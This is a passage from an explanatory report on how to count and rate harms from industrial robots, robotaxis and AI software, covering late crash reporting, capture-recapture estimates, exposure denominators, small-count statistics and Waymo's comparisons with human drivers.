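Tesla's answers were due on November 21, 2025, and there was no sign of a published outcome by early December 2026. Daily penalties for late reports are capped at about $139 million for a related series of violations. If NHTSA treated 120 late reports as separate violations in one series, the total would reach that cap after about six weeks of delay.

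Late reports can also create false trends. If a company submits 100 old crashes in July, a chart by submission date will have a spike in July even if few crashes happened that month. A chart by crash date puts them in the right months, but before July it would have shown too few crashes in those months. An analyst should use the crash date and record when they downloaded the file.

A company can also report a crash on time but leave out the most important part. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise's early reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. In a 2024 consent order with the agency, Cruise agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty. It separately agreed to pay $500,000 to resolve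 a federal criminal case, in which it admitted filing a false report.

The first report was enough to count this crash correctly, but anyone using it to judge the robotaxi's role would have been badly misled. Although the initial collision followed a human driver's mistake, the robotaxi was responsible for the dragging.

### Estimating the total from two lists

In Michigan, employers reported 213 amputations that hospitals had not, and hospitals reported 791 that employers had not. Some amputations were presumably missing from both lists, and capture-recapture is a way to estimate how many. The Danish scientist Carl Georg Johannes Petersen first tried it in the 1890s to estimate the number of plaice in a fjord, according to *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* (Gjertsen, Lund and Wergeland, 2022).

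Suppose list A has 30 robot deaths, list B has 20, and 12 deaths are on both. The two lists together have 30 + 20 − 12 = 38 different deaths. List B includes 12 of the 30 deaths on list A, or 40%. If it also includes 40% of all robot deaths, its 20 deaths must be 40% of the total, which is therefore 50. In one line:

estimated total = list A × list B ÷ number on both = 30 × 20 ÷ 12 = 50

The estimate implies that 12 deaths are on neither list, and that list A includes 60% of all the deaths and list B includes 40%.

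For the Michigan amputations, the formula gives 575 × 1,153 ÷ 362, or about 1,831 cases, which is 465 more than the known total. Reilly and colleagues also estimated 465 missed cases using a more elaborate model, with a 95% confidence interval of 370 to 561. Including the missed cases lowers the employers' reporting fraction from 42% to 31%. For hospital stays, Rosenman, Reilly and Wang estimated 1,505 to 1,953 missed cases, which would put the employers' reporting fraction between 26% and 29%.

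A Norwegian study allows a partial check on the method. Gjertsen and colleagues counted deaths from work injuries in land-based industries between 2000 and 2003. The labour inspectorate had recorded 171 deaths and the national mortality register 141, with 98 in both. This gave 214 known deaths and an estimated total of 246. The researchers then found 32 more deaths in two registers of compensation payments, which brought the known total to 246.

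The exact agreement was partly luck, since the 95% confidence interval ran from 216 to 279. Some deaths may also have been missing from all four registers, in which case 246 was too low. Using the inspectorate's list with one of the compensation registers gave an estimate of 265. Both estimates were much closer to the truth than the best single register, which listed only 171 deaths even though the country had unusually good records.

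Estimates from small lists are much less certain. In the robot example, an overlap of nine deaths instead of 12 would raise the estimate from 50 to 67, and an overlap of 15 would lower it to 40. Chapman's version of the formula, which statisticians often use for small samples, gives an estimate of 49, with a 95% range from the 38 known deaths to about 61.

### When the two-list estimate goes wrong

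The formula works only under certain conditions:

- Both lists cover the same place and period and use the same case definition.
- The analyst correctly identifies which cases are on both lists.
- Every entry is a real case.
- Being on one list doesn't make a case more or less likely to be on the other.

The first three depend mostly on careful work, but mistakes can change the estimate a lot. If misspelled names caused three of the 12 matches to be missed, the estimate would rise from 50 to 67. If five deaths that were only on list A turned out not to involve a robot, the estimate would fall from 50 to 42.

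The last condition, independence, is the hardest to meet. Suppose the editors of list B start copying cases from list A. They find no new deaths, so the known total stays at 38, but the overlap grows:

| | List A | List B | On both | Known deaths | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No copying | 30 | 20 | 12 | 38 | 50 |
| B copies six deaths from A | 30 | 26 | 18 | 38 | 43 |
| B copies every death from A | 30 | 38 | 30 | 38 | 38 |

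In the bottom row, the formula implies that no deaths are missing, although 12 still are. The estimate is wrong because the analyst treated copied records as independent confirmation. Two AI incident databases that rely on the same news stories would have this problem even if their editors never looked at each other's work.

Lists can also overlap too much because some cases are easier to find than others. For example, two lists might each include, without any copying, 80% of 50 deaths at large companies and 20% of 50 deaths at small ones. Each list then has 50 deaths, and on average 34 will be on both. The formula gives about 74 deaths instead of 100. An analyst who applied it separately to large and small companies would get 50 for each, and the right total.

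The estimate can be too high if the lists tend to cover different people. *Under-reporting of non-fatal occupational injuries among precarious and non-precarious workers in Sweden* combined two lists containing 82,949 injuries in total. The simple formula gives about 16,000 more that were missing from both. After adjusting for sex, age and country of birth, the study estimated 13,522. It also found that underreporting was 50% higher among workers in precarious jobs than in standard ones, so a single correction for everyone would have hidden this difference.

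With only two lists, an analyst can't tell from the counts whether the lists are independent. With a third, the analyst can test for dependence, as Gjertsen and colleagues did for the Norwegian registers. Otherwise the analyst has to find out how each list was made. For example, the same company reports a crash to both NHTSA and California, so a crash it never hears of will be missing from both lists, and the estimate will be too low. Police reports would make a better second list for NHTSA's files, although some companies learn of crashes from the police.

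### Auditing a random sample

Another approach, which doesn't require two independent lists, is to closely examine a random sample of records and count the cases the usual method missed. For Level 2 crashes, NHTSA could randomly select 1,000 police-reported air bag crashes involving cars with a Level 2 system, then get the data from each car. Suppose the system had been on within 30 seconds of 80 of the crashes, and 50 of those 80 were in NHTSA's files. The reporting fraction would be about 63%, with a 95% range of roughly 52% to 73%. NHTSA could also calculate the fraction separately for each carmaker, which would help with the problem of unequal telemetry but require a larger sample.

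A simple random sample would be nearly useless for estimating missed robot deaths. Layne's average was about one robot-related death in every 3,200 deaths at work, so a sample of 1,000 would probably contain none. A better approach would be to sample the narratives most likely to include missed cases, such as deaths involving machinery that the keyword search did not return. If there were 2,000 of these and a careful reading of 200 found one robot death, the best estimate would be ten missed deaths, with a 95% range from one to about 55. If the reader found none, there could still be as many as 30. With numbers this small, it might be better for NIOSH to have someone read all 2,000.

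An audit can find only cases that left some record. It can correct for a missing keyword or a wrong code, but not for a crash that nobody reported to the police or an injury that nobody linked to a robot. Asking people directly can sometimes fill those gaps, but many don't reply. When Reilly and colleagues wrote to 184 patients whose hospital records lacked the employer's name or enough detail about the accident, only 19 answered.

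## Choosing the measure of exposure

Even a complete count of deaths caused by robots or of robotaxi crashes doesn't show how dangerous the machines are until an analyst divides it by exposure, which can usually be measured in several ways. The choice of measure can change which of two robotaxi fleets looks safer, because one may have fewer crashes per mile and the other fewer per trip.

A good denominator covers the same machines, places and period as the numerator. If a company's crashes come from ten cities and its mileage from only five of them, the rate will be too high. The denominator should also suit the severity of the harm. A robotaxi driving slowly through a car park can scrape a bumper but will hardly ever kill anyone, so those miles belong in a rate for all crashes but make a death rate misleadingly low. Above all, a denominator should measure real opportunities for harm. It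 should leave out the hours a welding robot runs in a locked cage, where it can't hit anyone.

### Deaths per installed robot

Layne found nine robot-related deaths in 2003–2007 and nine in 2013–2017, but had no measure of exposure. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR) estimates how many industrial robots each country has in use, which makes it possible to calculate a rough rate of deaths per robot.

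The early figure comes from UNECE's *Worldwide investment in industrial robots up 17% in 2004* (2005), a press release by a United Nations commission that worked with IFR at the time. It gives a North American total of 121,937 robots at the end of 2004. Subtracting 4,517 in Canada and 2,137 in Mexico leaves about 115,300 in the United States. The later figure comes from JARA's *Operational stock of industrial robots at year-end in selected countries*, a table of IFR data from the Japanese Robot Association. It lists 234,245 US robots at the end of 2015, 6.7% more than a year earlier, which implies about 219,500 at the end of 2014. Each estimate is for a date six months before the middle of its period.

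| | 2003–2007 | 2013–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Robot-related deaths | 9 | 9 |
| US robots near the middle of the period | 115,300 | 219,500 |
| Robot-years (robots × 5 years) | 576,500 | 1,097,500 |
| Deaths per 100,000 robots per year | 1.6 | 0.8 |

There were nine deaths in each period, but deaths per robot fell by almost half. With so few deaths, chance could produce a fall of this size, and the figures for the number of robots are also weak.

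Nobody counts the robots that are actually in use. IFR adds up the installations of the last 12 years, which assumes that every robot works for exactly 12 years. IFR's *World Robotics Industrial Robots* (2019) reports that a pilot study suggested a service life closer to 15 years, while US tax law uses five. UNECE estimated that 848,000 robots were in use worldwide at the end of 2004 if robots last 12 years, and 1.12 million if they last 15. If a 15-year life raised the US count in the same proportion, the early death rate would be 1.2 instead of 1.6.

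The early stock figure may also be too low because, before 2004, IFR's North American data included only what members of the regional trade association reported. Robots from those years made up most of the 2004 total. If the members' reports left out many installations, the true early rate was lower and the improvement smaller.

The numerator and denominator also cover different machines. IFR leaves out automated guided vehicles, but seven of Layne's 41 deaths involved mobile robots, and Layne doesn't give their dates. If all seven happened in 2013–2017 and involved vehicles that IFR leaves out, only two deaths in that period would involve machines IFR counts, and the later rate would be 0.2. If all seven happened in 2003–2007 instead, the early rate would be 0.3, and deaths per robot would have more than doubled. The truth is probably closer to the first extreme, since mobile robots spread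 later. IFR also excludes automated storage and retrieval systems, so its total probably would not have included the machine that killed Robert Williams in 1979.

Even with perfect data, deaths per robot could fall without work next to a robot becoming any safer. Suppose new robots jam half as often as old ones. Workers would enter the cages half as often, and deaths per robot would halve, although each entry would be as dangerous as before. The workers would benefit, but from more reliable robots rather than better guards or sensors.

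The rate is still useful for planning a new count of deaths. IFR's *U.S. Lags China in Factory Robot Deployment by 5 to 1 Ratio* (2025) gives the latest count of industrial robots in American factories as 393,700. At the 2013–2017 rate, that many robots would be involved in about three deaths a year. Someone who searched the 2024 records and found ten deaths would have good reason to check for a change in the robots, the search terms or the injury codes.

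### Time spent within a robot's reach

To see how much the alternatives differ, suppose a factory has 1,000 workers and 100 robots, and robots injure four people in a year.

| Measure of exposure | Amount in the year | Injury rate |
|---|---|---|
| Installed robots | 100 | 4 per 100 robots |
| Robot operating hours | 500,000 | 8 per million hours |
| Hours worked by all staff | 2 million | 2 per million hours |
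| Hours people spend within a robot's reach | 4,000 | 1,000 per million hours |

The number of robots is easy to get, but it counts a robot that runs for one shift the same as one that runs for three. Operating hours account for this difference, but they fall when a robot keeps breaking down, even though the danger rises because more people enter its cage to fix it.

Workplace injury rates are usually calculated per hour worked by all staff. This suits hazards that everyone shares, but robots are concentrated in certain industries. In 2012, according to IFR's *World Robotics 2013 Industrial Robots* (2013), the US car industry had 1,091 robots for every 10,000 employees, and all other sectors had 76. A national rate per worker therefore mostly averages over people who never go near a robot.

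The same thing happens inside the factory. Suppose that 20 of its workers do maintenance, each spends 100 hours a year within a robot's reach, and together they suffer three of the four injuries. Their rate is 75 injuries per million hours worked, while the rate for the whole factory is two. If the company hired another 1,000 people to work in an office, the factory's rate would fall to one, though the maintenance workers would be in as much danger as before.

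Hours within reach also help to explain the difference. The other 980 workers spend a total of 2,000 hours there, the same as the maintenance staff, and have one injury. The injury rate per hour within reach is three times as high for maintenance workers. The rest of the difference arises because each maintenance worker spends about 49 times as long there as each of the other workers. Better repair procedures would lower the risk per hour, and robots that need fewer repairs would reduce the number of hours.

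Without exposure data, it is easy to misidentify the group most at risk. *Working Safely with Robot Workers*, by Murashov, Hearl and Howard, describes a widely cited 1987 report on 32 robot accidents, which involved 23 line workers, six maintenance workers and three programmers, and repeats its finding that line workers are at greatest risk. But if line workers spent ten times as many hours near robots as maintenance workers did, the maintenance workers' accident rate per hour was 2.6 times the line workers' rate. The finding holds only if line workers spent less than about four times as many hours near robots as maintenance workers did.

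Murashov and colleagues also write that injuries have happened most often during corrective maintenance. This can be consistent with the 1987 figures, though it seems to contradict them, because a line worker who clears a jam is doing maintenance whatever their job title. The operator who died in 1984 may have been doing something similar when he went in to clear scrap metal. Exposure hours should therefore be counted by task rather than by job.

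Few employers are likely to record time within reach of a robot, but many could. Where a cage has the kind of gate that NIOSH recommended in 1984, the controller that stops the robot could also log how long the gate stays open. The log would miss anyone who climbed over a rail, and it wouldn't show how many people had gone in. It also wouldn't cover cobots, which work without a cage. Cobots need a separate injury rate, because a person may stand next to a slow, light cobot for a whole shift, and adding those hours to the hours inside cages would lower the combined rate even if neither kind of robot had become safer.

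### Miles, trips and hours on the road

For vehicles, the usual denominator is miles driven. It works well for tracking one fleet on the same roads over time, but less well for comparing fleets that do different work. In an invented example, one robotaxi fleet makes short trips in a crowded city centre and another makes longer trips in the suburbs. Human drivers have six crashes per million miles on the city roads and three on the suburban ones.

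| | City fleet | Suburban fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes | 8 | 8 |
| Miles | 1 million | 2 million |
| Trips | 500,000 | 200,000 |
| Vehicle-hours | 100,000 | 80,000 |
| Crashes per million miles | 8 | 4 |
| Crashes per 100,000 trips | 1.6 | 4 |
| Crashes per 10,000 vehicle-hours | 0.8 | 1 |
| Crashes human drivers would have had over the same miles | 6 | 6 |

The city fleet looks twice as dangerous per mile, and the suburban fleet looks two and a half times as dangerous per trip. Weighting the miles by type of road removes the difference, with each fleet having a third more crashes than human drivers would have had.

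The right measure depends on what it will be used for. A passenger deciding whether to take a robotaxi home needs the risk per trip. A city that expects robotaxis to replace a certain amount of human driving needs the risk per mile on its own streets. Vehicle-hours are better for crashes that happen while a car is standing still, like the one at the red light in Atlanta, because a robotaxi waiting at the kerb for its next passenger can be hit without adding any mileage.

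The weighting matters a lot. Waymo estimates that human drivers have 2.03 crashes with a reported injury per million miles in Phoenix and 7.25 in San Francisco, on the kinds of streets where its cars operate. A fleet that drove exactly as well as those drivers, with 80% of its miles in Phoenix and 20% in San Francisco, would have 3.1 injury crashes per million miles. If it reversed those proportions, its rate would double to 6.2 with no change in how well the cars drive.

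Waymo also weights the figures for human drivers toward the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It can't adjust for the time of day, because the public mileage data for human drivers are annual averages. Crash rates are usually higher late at night, so a robotaxi fleet that did much of its driving then would look worse than it should.

### Where the mileage comes from

Michael Santoro, a professor of management, argues in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (2026) that automated vehicles are "the one AI domain where the denominator problem largely does not exist". According to Santoro, regulators can observe both crashes and exposure through mandatory reports to NHTSA, vehicle registrations and data transmitted by cars, so they can compare crashes per million miles across companies and places.

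NHTSA's description of its data contradicts much of this. NHTSA says its Standing General Order doesn't require companies to report how many vehicles they have made, how many they operate or how far those vehicles travel. The agency therefore doesn't adjust its crash counts for exposure, and it warns that a company with more crashes may simply have more cars driving more miles.

Santoro is right that miles are a sensible unit for automated vehicles and that the companies could supply them. But for most of these vehicles the public still lacks the mileage needed to calculate a rate, and Santoro's other two sources don't provide it. Registrations can show how many cars there are but not how far they drove with the system on, and the data that cars transmit go to the manufacturers. Chatbots don't even have an agreed unit of exposure.

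The gap is widest for Level 2 systems. Turning Motorhead's count of 950 air bag crashes in Teslas using driver assistance into a rate requires the number of miles Teslas drove with the assistance on, which NHTSA's files don't contain. Total mileage is a poor substitute. If a million cars each travel 10,000 miles a year and their drivers use the system for a fifth of that distance, 100 crashes with the system on come to 10 per billion total miles but 50 per billion miles with it on.

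Even the right mileage would not match the crash reports exactly, because the order also covers crashes in the 30 seconds after a driver switches the system off, and a car at 60 mph travels half a mile in that time. The crash reports therefore cover 5% more distance than the mileage does if drivers use the system for ten miles at a time, and 50% more if they use it for one mile at a time.

For robotaxis, the best mileage figures come from Waymo, which publishes them voluntarily. Its cars had driven 220.6 million miles without a human driver by the end of March 2026, including 80.6 million in Phoenix and 67.1 million in and around San Francisco. Waymo says the total was over 270 million by the end of June.

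Anyone who combines these figures with NHTSA's files has to make several adjustments:

- The mileage covers five metropolitan areas, so crashes anywhere else have to come out of the numerator.
- It excludes miles with a human driver in the car, while NHTSA's files include crashes of test vehicles with someone behind the wheel.
- The dates have to match. NHTSA's charts in mid-2026 included crashes up to May 15. Dividing all of Waymo's crashes to that date by its miles to the end of March would make the rate about 11% too high, if the fleet drove at a steady pace that spring.

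A bigger weakness is that Waymo chooses what to publish. Other companies do not have to publish their rates, and those with good results have more reason to, so the published rates could make the industry look safer than it is.

In April 2026, California adopted rules that require autonomous vehicle companies to report vehicle miles traveled, with some provisions taking effect later, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). What a company must report depends on its type of permit and on whether the vehicle needs a driver, according to the law firm Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

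In California, a company moves through permits for testing with a safety driver, driverless testing and then commercial service. Older mileage figures from test permits may leave out the commercial miles. Suppose a company has two crashes in a million test miles and 18 in nine million commercial miles, a rate of two per million in each case. Dividing all 20 crashes by the test mileage alone would give 20 per million, which is ten times too high.

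Even complete reports from California would leave out many miles, because only about 54% of Waymo's 220.6 million miles were in the state and the state's rules don't cover Level 2 cars. NHTSA could add one field to its order for the miles each company drove each month in each state with the system on. That would improve estimates of crash rates more than any further detail about the crashes.

### Choosing a unit for AI software

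A mile is roughly the same amount of driving for any two cars on the same road. AI software has no equivalent unit, because one use may be a question about the weather and the next an instruction to rewrite a company's payroll system. The main possible measures of exposure for AI software suit different harms.

| Measure | Harm it suits | When it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | A single dangerous answer | Conversations get longer or shorter |
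| Conversations | Harm that develops during an exchange | People keep one conversation open for months |
| Users | Harm that builds up over weeks | Some people use the system daily and others once a year |
| Decisions | Unfair hiring or lending | Nobody records whether AI took part |
| Agent-hours | Damage by software that acts on its own | Faster models do more in each hour |

Queries are the easiest to count, since a company's servers already log them. Suppose a chatbot has ten million conversations a month with five queries each, and 100 of the conversations do harm. The rate is two harmful conversations per million queries. If people start asking ten queries per conversation and 100 conversations still do harm, the rate per query halves while the rate per conversation doesn't change. For a harm such as encouraging a delusion, which may take many messages, the rate per conversation or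 per user is more informative.

Agent-hours have a similar flaw. Suppose an AI agent deletes the wrong files once in every 1,000 tasks, and each task takes an hour. A new model makes this mistake at the same rate per task but finishes each task in 15 minutes. Its rate per agent-hour is four times as high, even though a customer with 1,000 tasks would lose files no more often. Completed tasks would be a better denominator in this case if the tasks were of similar size. Hours make more sense for an agent that monitors a network continuously and has no separate tasks to count.

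Sometimes the right unit is obvious but no figure is available. Santoro cites a Harvard Business School report that an estimated 99% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track job applicants, and that over 90% of employers with such systems rely on them for initial screening. Those figures give a good idea of how many employers use the software, but calculating a rate of discrimination requires the number of applicants it rejects. Employers don't have to disclose when AI screens a candidate, and vendors don't report their volumes. For deepfakes, even the right unit is unclear. Santoro suggests counting the files generated, the people who see them, or the situations in which one could do damage, but no registry covers any of these.

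### Three rates from one count of medical harms

Santoro considers medicine the hardest case and proposes three possible denominators. The first is every model output, including risk scores that no doctor sees. The second is every decision in which the AI makes a recommendation and a clinician responds. The third is every patient encounter in which an AI system is active in any way.

Suppose a hospital finds 20 patients in a year who came to harm after an AI system had a part in their care:

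| Denominator | Number in the year | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Model outputs | 10 million | 2 per million |
| AI-assisted decisions | 200,000 | 100 per million |
| Patient encounters with AI | 50,000 | 400 per million |

A company selling the software could truthfully advertise two harms per million and a patients' group could truthfully report 400, so neither figure means much without its unit of exposure.

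The rate per output is also the easiest to manipulate. If the hospital set its software to update every risk score twice as often, the number of outputs could double and the rate would fall to one per million, with no benefit to patients. The rate per encounter gives the same weight to a visit in which AI suggested the diagnosis as to one in which it only sorted the appointment list. Switching on a harmless scheduling tool for every patient would therefore make the hospital's AI look safer.

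Decisions are the best of the three measures for judging advice to doctors, because they count the occasions when AI could have changed the treatment. Most electronic health records don't flag these decisions yet, though Santoro thinks better logging could solve that. The numerator would also have to change, to include only harms that followed a recommendation. If five of the 20 patients were harmed because the software failed to raise an alarm, the clinician had no recommendation to respond to. Leaving out those five cases lowers the rate to 75 per million decisions, and the hospital would need a separate rate for missed alarms.

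We can't conclude from any of these rates that AI caused the harm. Santoro points out that showing that would require a controlled comparison with care that didn't use AI. If similar patients were harmed in 600 of every million encounters without AI, a rate of 400 might be an improvement.

Santoro also wants hospitals to break the denominator down by race, gender, insurance status and type of care. In the invented hospital, suppose uninsured patients account for 5,000 of the 50,000 encounters and eight of the 20 harms. Their rate is 1,600 per million, six times the 267 per million for everyone else. The hospital could calculate these rates only if it recorded insurance status for all 50,000 encounters, not just for the 20 patients who were harmed.

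## Calculating a rate from few events and comparing it with human drivers

Eight of the 20 harmed patients in the invented hospital were uninsured. Even if nothing about the hospital changed, chance could easily make that number five or 12 the next year, which would move the rate for uninsured patients from 1,600 per million encounters to 1,000 or 2,400. Deaths involving robots and robotaxis are rare enough that chance can move their rates just as much.

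### How much chance affects a small count

Statisticians usually describe rare events with the Poisson model, which assumes that events happen independently and at a steady average rate. If the average is m events per period, the chance of exactly k events is

chance of k events = e^(−m) × m^k ÷ k!

where e is about 2.718 and k! is k × (k − 1) × … × 1, with 0! equal to 1.

Layne counted 41 robot-related deaths in 26 years, an average of 1.58 a year. At that rate, about 21% of years would have no deaths and about 2% would have five or more. The chance of at least one year with five or more deaths in 26 years is about 45%, so a newspaper could easily report a record year for robot deaths when the danger hadn't changed.

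A confidence interval reverses the calculation, starting with the count and giving the range of averages that could plausibly have produced it. For nine deaths, the range is 4.1 to 17.1. If the average were 4.1, nine or more deaths would happen only 2.5% of the time, and if it were 17.1, nine or fewer would be equally unlikely.

| Events counted | Exact 95% interval for the underlying average |
|---|---|
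| 0 | 0 to 3.7 |
| 1 | 0.03 to 5.6 |
| 3 | 0.6 to 8.8 |
| 9 | 4.1 to 17.1 |
| 41 | 29.4 to 55.6 |

Layne found nine deaths in 2003–2007 and nine in 2013–2017, while the number of robots almost doubled. The best estimate is that deaths per robot fell by 47%, but the 95% interval runs from a fall of 82% to a rise of 49%, so these counts can't establish whether the rate rose or fell. For a rise from nine deaths to be statistically significant, a later five-year period would need at least 21.

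The interval of 29.4 to 55.6 deaths accounts only for chance. NIOSH's earlier count of 61 deaths is above it, even though that count covered two fewer years. The unexplained disagreement about which deaths to count therefore adds more uncertainty than chance does.

The interval is also too narrow if events aren't independent. A crash that kills three people is one event, so an analyst should count fatal crashes rather than deaths. Crashes in a robotaxi fleet may not be independent either, because every car may run the same software and one bad update could cause several crashes in a week.

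### How many miles without a death are enough

The Poisson formula also gives a limit for a fleet that has had no deaths. The expected number of deaths is the rate multiplied by the exposure, so the chance of none is e^(−rate × exposure). To find the highest rate that is still plausible, set that chance at 5%:

e^(−rate × exposure) = 0.05

rate × exposure = 3.0

This is the rule of three: zero events rule out, with 95% confidence, any rate above three divided by the exposure. (The table gives 3.7 for zero events because a two-sided interval leaves only 2.5% at the upper end.)

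A fleet would need to drive 250 million miles without a death to show that its rate was lower than 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, a typical recent figure for US roads. The required distance increases as human driving gets safer. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) gives a rate of 1.10, which would require 272 million miles.

The human benchmark also depends on who counts the deaths. *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026*, from the nonprofit National Safety Council, gives a rate of 1.12 for that half-year, 3.4% lower than in the first half of 2025. That implies a rate of about 1.16 for the first half of 2025, whereas NHTSA's figures for the same months give 1.05. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) puts the first quarter of 2026 at 0.99, but first quarters usually have lower rates than the rest of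 the year, so that figure would be a poor annual benchmark.

Kalra and Paddock (2016) made this calculation well known in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Using a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, they calculated that automated cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would have taken 12.5 years to cover that distance. Waymo, whose fleet is now far larger, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, about 50 million of them in the last three months. At that pace, driving 275 million miles takes about 16 months.

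A unit error in this calculation can make a new fleet look much safer than the evidence allows. For zero deaths in 7.14 million miles, the upper limit is three divided by 7.14 million, or about 0.42 deaths per million miles, which equals 42 per 100 million. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives the limit as about 0.42 per 100 million miles, which would be well below the human rate. With the correct limit, the fleet could have been almost 40 times as deadly as human drivers and still have had no deaths over that distance.

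People have also died in crashes involving Waymo vehicles. According to the website Humanoid Liability, a Tesla going about 95 mph hit several stopped vehicles in San Francisco on January 19, 2025, including an empty Waymo at a red light, and a 27-year-old man died. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports that a man in Dallas died in August 2026 after a car hit him and he then hit a Waymo in the opposite lane. The Dallas death can't be counted in a rate based on the 271.3 million miles, because Waymo's published mileage stops at the end of June and doesn't include Dallas.

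The San Francisco crash belongs in the rate even though the Waymo was stopped. The human benchmark would have included the same crash if a human driver had been waiting at the light, so leaving such crashes out only for robotaxis would bias the comparison.

The national death rate is the wrong benchmark for such a count, however, because it counts people killed instead of vehicles in fatal crashes, and it includes freeways. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), provide figures for a closer match. In the urban areas where Waymo operated from 2021 to 2024, human drivers were in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles off the freeways, or about 2.2 per 100 million miles. The choice of benchmark changes the required distance by a factor of two, and so can one or two crashes:

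| Fatal crashes so far | Miles needed to show a rate below 1.1 per 100 million | Miles needed to show a rate below 2.2 per 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 272 million | 136 million |
| 1 | 431 million | 216 million |
| 2 | 572 million | 286 million |

Waymo would meet the 2.2 benchmark with one fatal crash in 271.3 million miles, but not with two. Waymo says it doesn't yet have enough miles to test deaths separately, and it publishes no such result, which is sensible when a single crash could reverse the conclusion.

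### When one side reports more of its crashes

More common outcomes reduce the problem of chance, but they introduce another, because robotaxi companies report minor crashes that human drivers often don't. In terms of the reporting fraction:

recorded ratio = true ratio × robotaxi reporting fraction ÷ human reporting fraction

Suppose the records contain every robotaxi crash but only half of human drivers' crashes, and both groups have four recorded crashes per million miles. They would appear to crash equally often, but the human drivers' true rate would be eight per million miles, twice that of the robotaxis.

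Teoh and colleagues read the narratives in NHTSA's files. They reduced 1,692 records to 977 separate incidents, then removed those that were not crashes and those that happened off public roads or with the automation off. For each of the 736 that remained, they asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had not had expensive sensors and a company's name on its side. At least two of the three researchers had to agree; otherwise, all three discussed the case.

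Whether Waymo looks safer than human drivers depends on which of its crashes are counted as police-reported. Waymo had 372 reported crashes that met the study's other conditions in about 50 million driverless miles, or about 7.4 per million miles. Human drivers had 4.06 police-reported crash involvements per million miles in the same areas.

| Waymo crashes counted | Number | Per million miles | Compared with human drivers |
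|---|---|---|---|
| Every reported crash | 372 | 7.4 | 83% higher |
| Those a reasonable person would or might report | 64 | 1.28 | 68% lower |
| Those a reasonable person would clearly report | 25 | 0.50 | 88% lower |

Teoh and colleagues used the middle row as their main result, which has a 95% interval of 60% to 75% lower. Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 81% lower than the human rate. Both comparisons weight the human rates by where people drove. Weighting them by Waymo's mix of miles in the four cities instead changes the reductions only slightly, to 67% and 79%.

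Judging what a reasonable person would report is subjective, so the researchers also checked which records mentioned police involvement. Records did so for 68% of the crashes they thought people would clearly report, 42% of the "maybe" cases and 16% of the rest. They concluded that their method was conservative, meaning that if anything it counted too many robotaxi crashes. That is open to doubt, because the percentages imply that police were involved in about 180 of the 736 crashes, more than the 159 that the researchers counted as reportable. If the same percentages apply to Waymo's driverless cars, police were involved in about 83 of their crashes, which would make Waymo's rate 59% lower than the human rate instead of 68%. Police can attend a crash without filing a report, so 83 may be too high a count of police-reported crashes, but the gap is large even if that figure is used.

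The units also have to match. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) divides automated-vehicle incidents in the AI Incident Database by autonomous miles driven in California. It calls the result, 1.67 incidents per million miles, comparable to a human rate of about 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles. It also warns that the database includes near misses and that some of the incidents happened outside California.

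Those two figures also differ because one counts crashes per mile driven by everybody and the other counts incidents per mile driven by one group. Waymo explains the problem with two cars that each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. There has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had one crash in 100 miles. A robotaxi fleet's rate should be compared with the per-driver rate. The whole United States had 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles in 2022, so using the crash rate makes human drivers look over 40% safer than they are.

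### What Waymo has published

Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers on a public web page that it updates regularly. The version with data through June 2026 covers Phoenix, Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo takes its own crashes from the reports that NHTSA requires, and human crashes from police records for the same areas. It weights the human figures by area, limits them to passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways.

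The table gives approximate numbers of crashes, calculated from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes. The intervals treat the human rate as exact. This is reasonable because human drivers cover billions of miles in these cities, so nearly all the statistical uncertainty comes from Waymo's smaller crash counts.

| Worst outcome in the crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
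|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Air bag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

Injury crashes fell by 93% for pedestrians, 86% for cyclists and 82% for motorcyclists. These results include crashes that other people caused.

Only the last row of the table corrects for human crashes that nobody reported to the police. Waymo uses NHTSA's estimate that about 32% of injury crashes go unreported, which raises the human rate by nearly half. Without the correction, Waymo's injury crash rate would still be 74% lower than the human rate, instead of 82% lower. Waymo leaves the other two outcomes uncorrected because it has no good estimate of how many air bag crashes go unreported. If some do, the true reduction in air bag crashes is larger than the table shows.

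Counting serious-injury and air bag crashes is a compromise between counting only deaths and counting every minor crash. These crashes are more frequent than deaths, so the results reach statistical significance sooner, and people are more likely to report them than minor crashes. Air bag deployment is an especially useful measure because an air bag either deploys or doesn't, so nobody has to judge how badly someone was hurt. Waymo groups deaths with serious injuries so that a system that killed people instead of injuring them wouldn't look safer.

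The serious-injury result is the most striking but also the least certain. Waymo requests police reports to decide which crashes count, and it marks a case as "unknown" if the report doesn't arrive in time. Only three crashes were confirmed, so two more would lower the reduction from 95% to 91%. The result also doesn't establish a 95% fall in deaths, because a rare failure at high speed could kill people while adding little to the number of injuries.

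Waymo also cites a simulation in which its software drove through reconstructions of fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The simulation suggests that the software could prevent many deaths, but it can't include new kinds of crash that only an automated car would cause.

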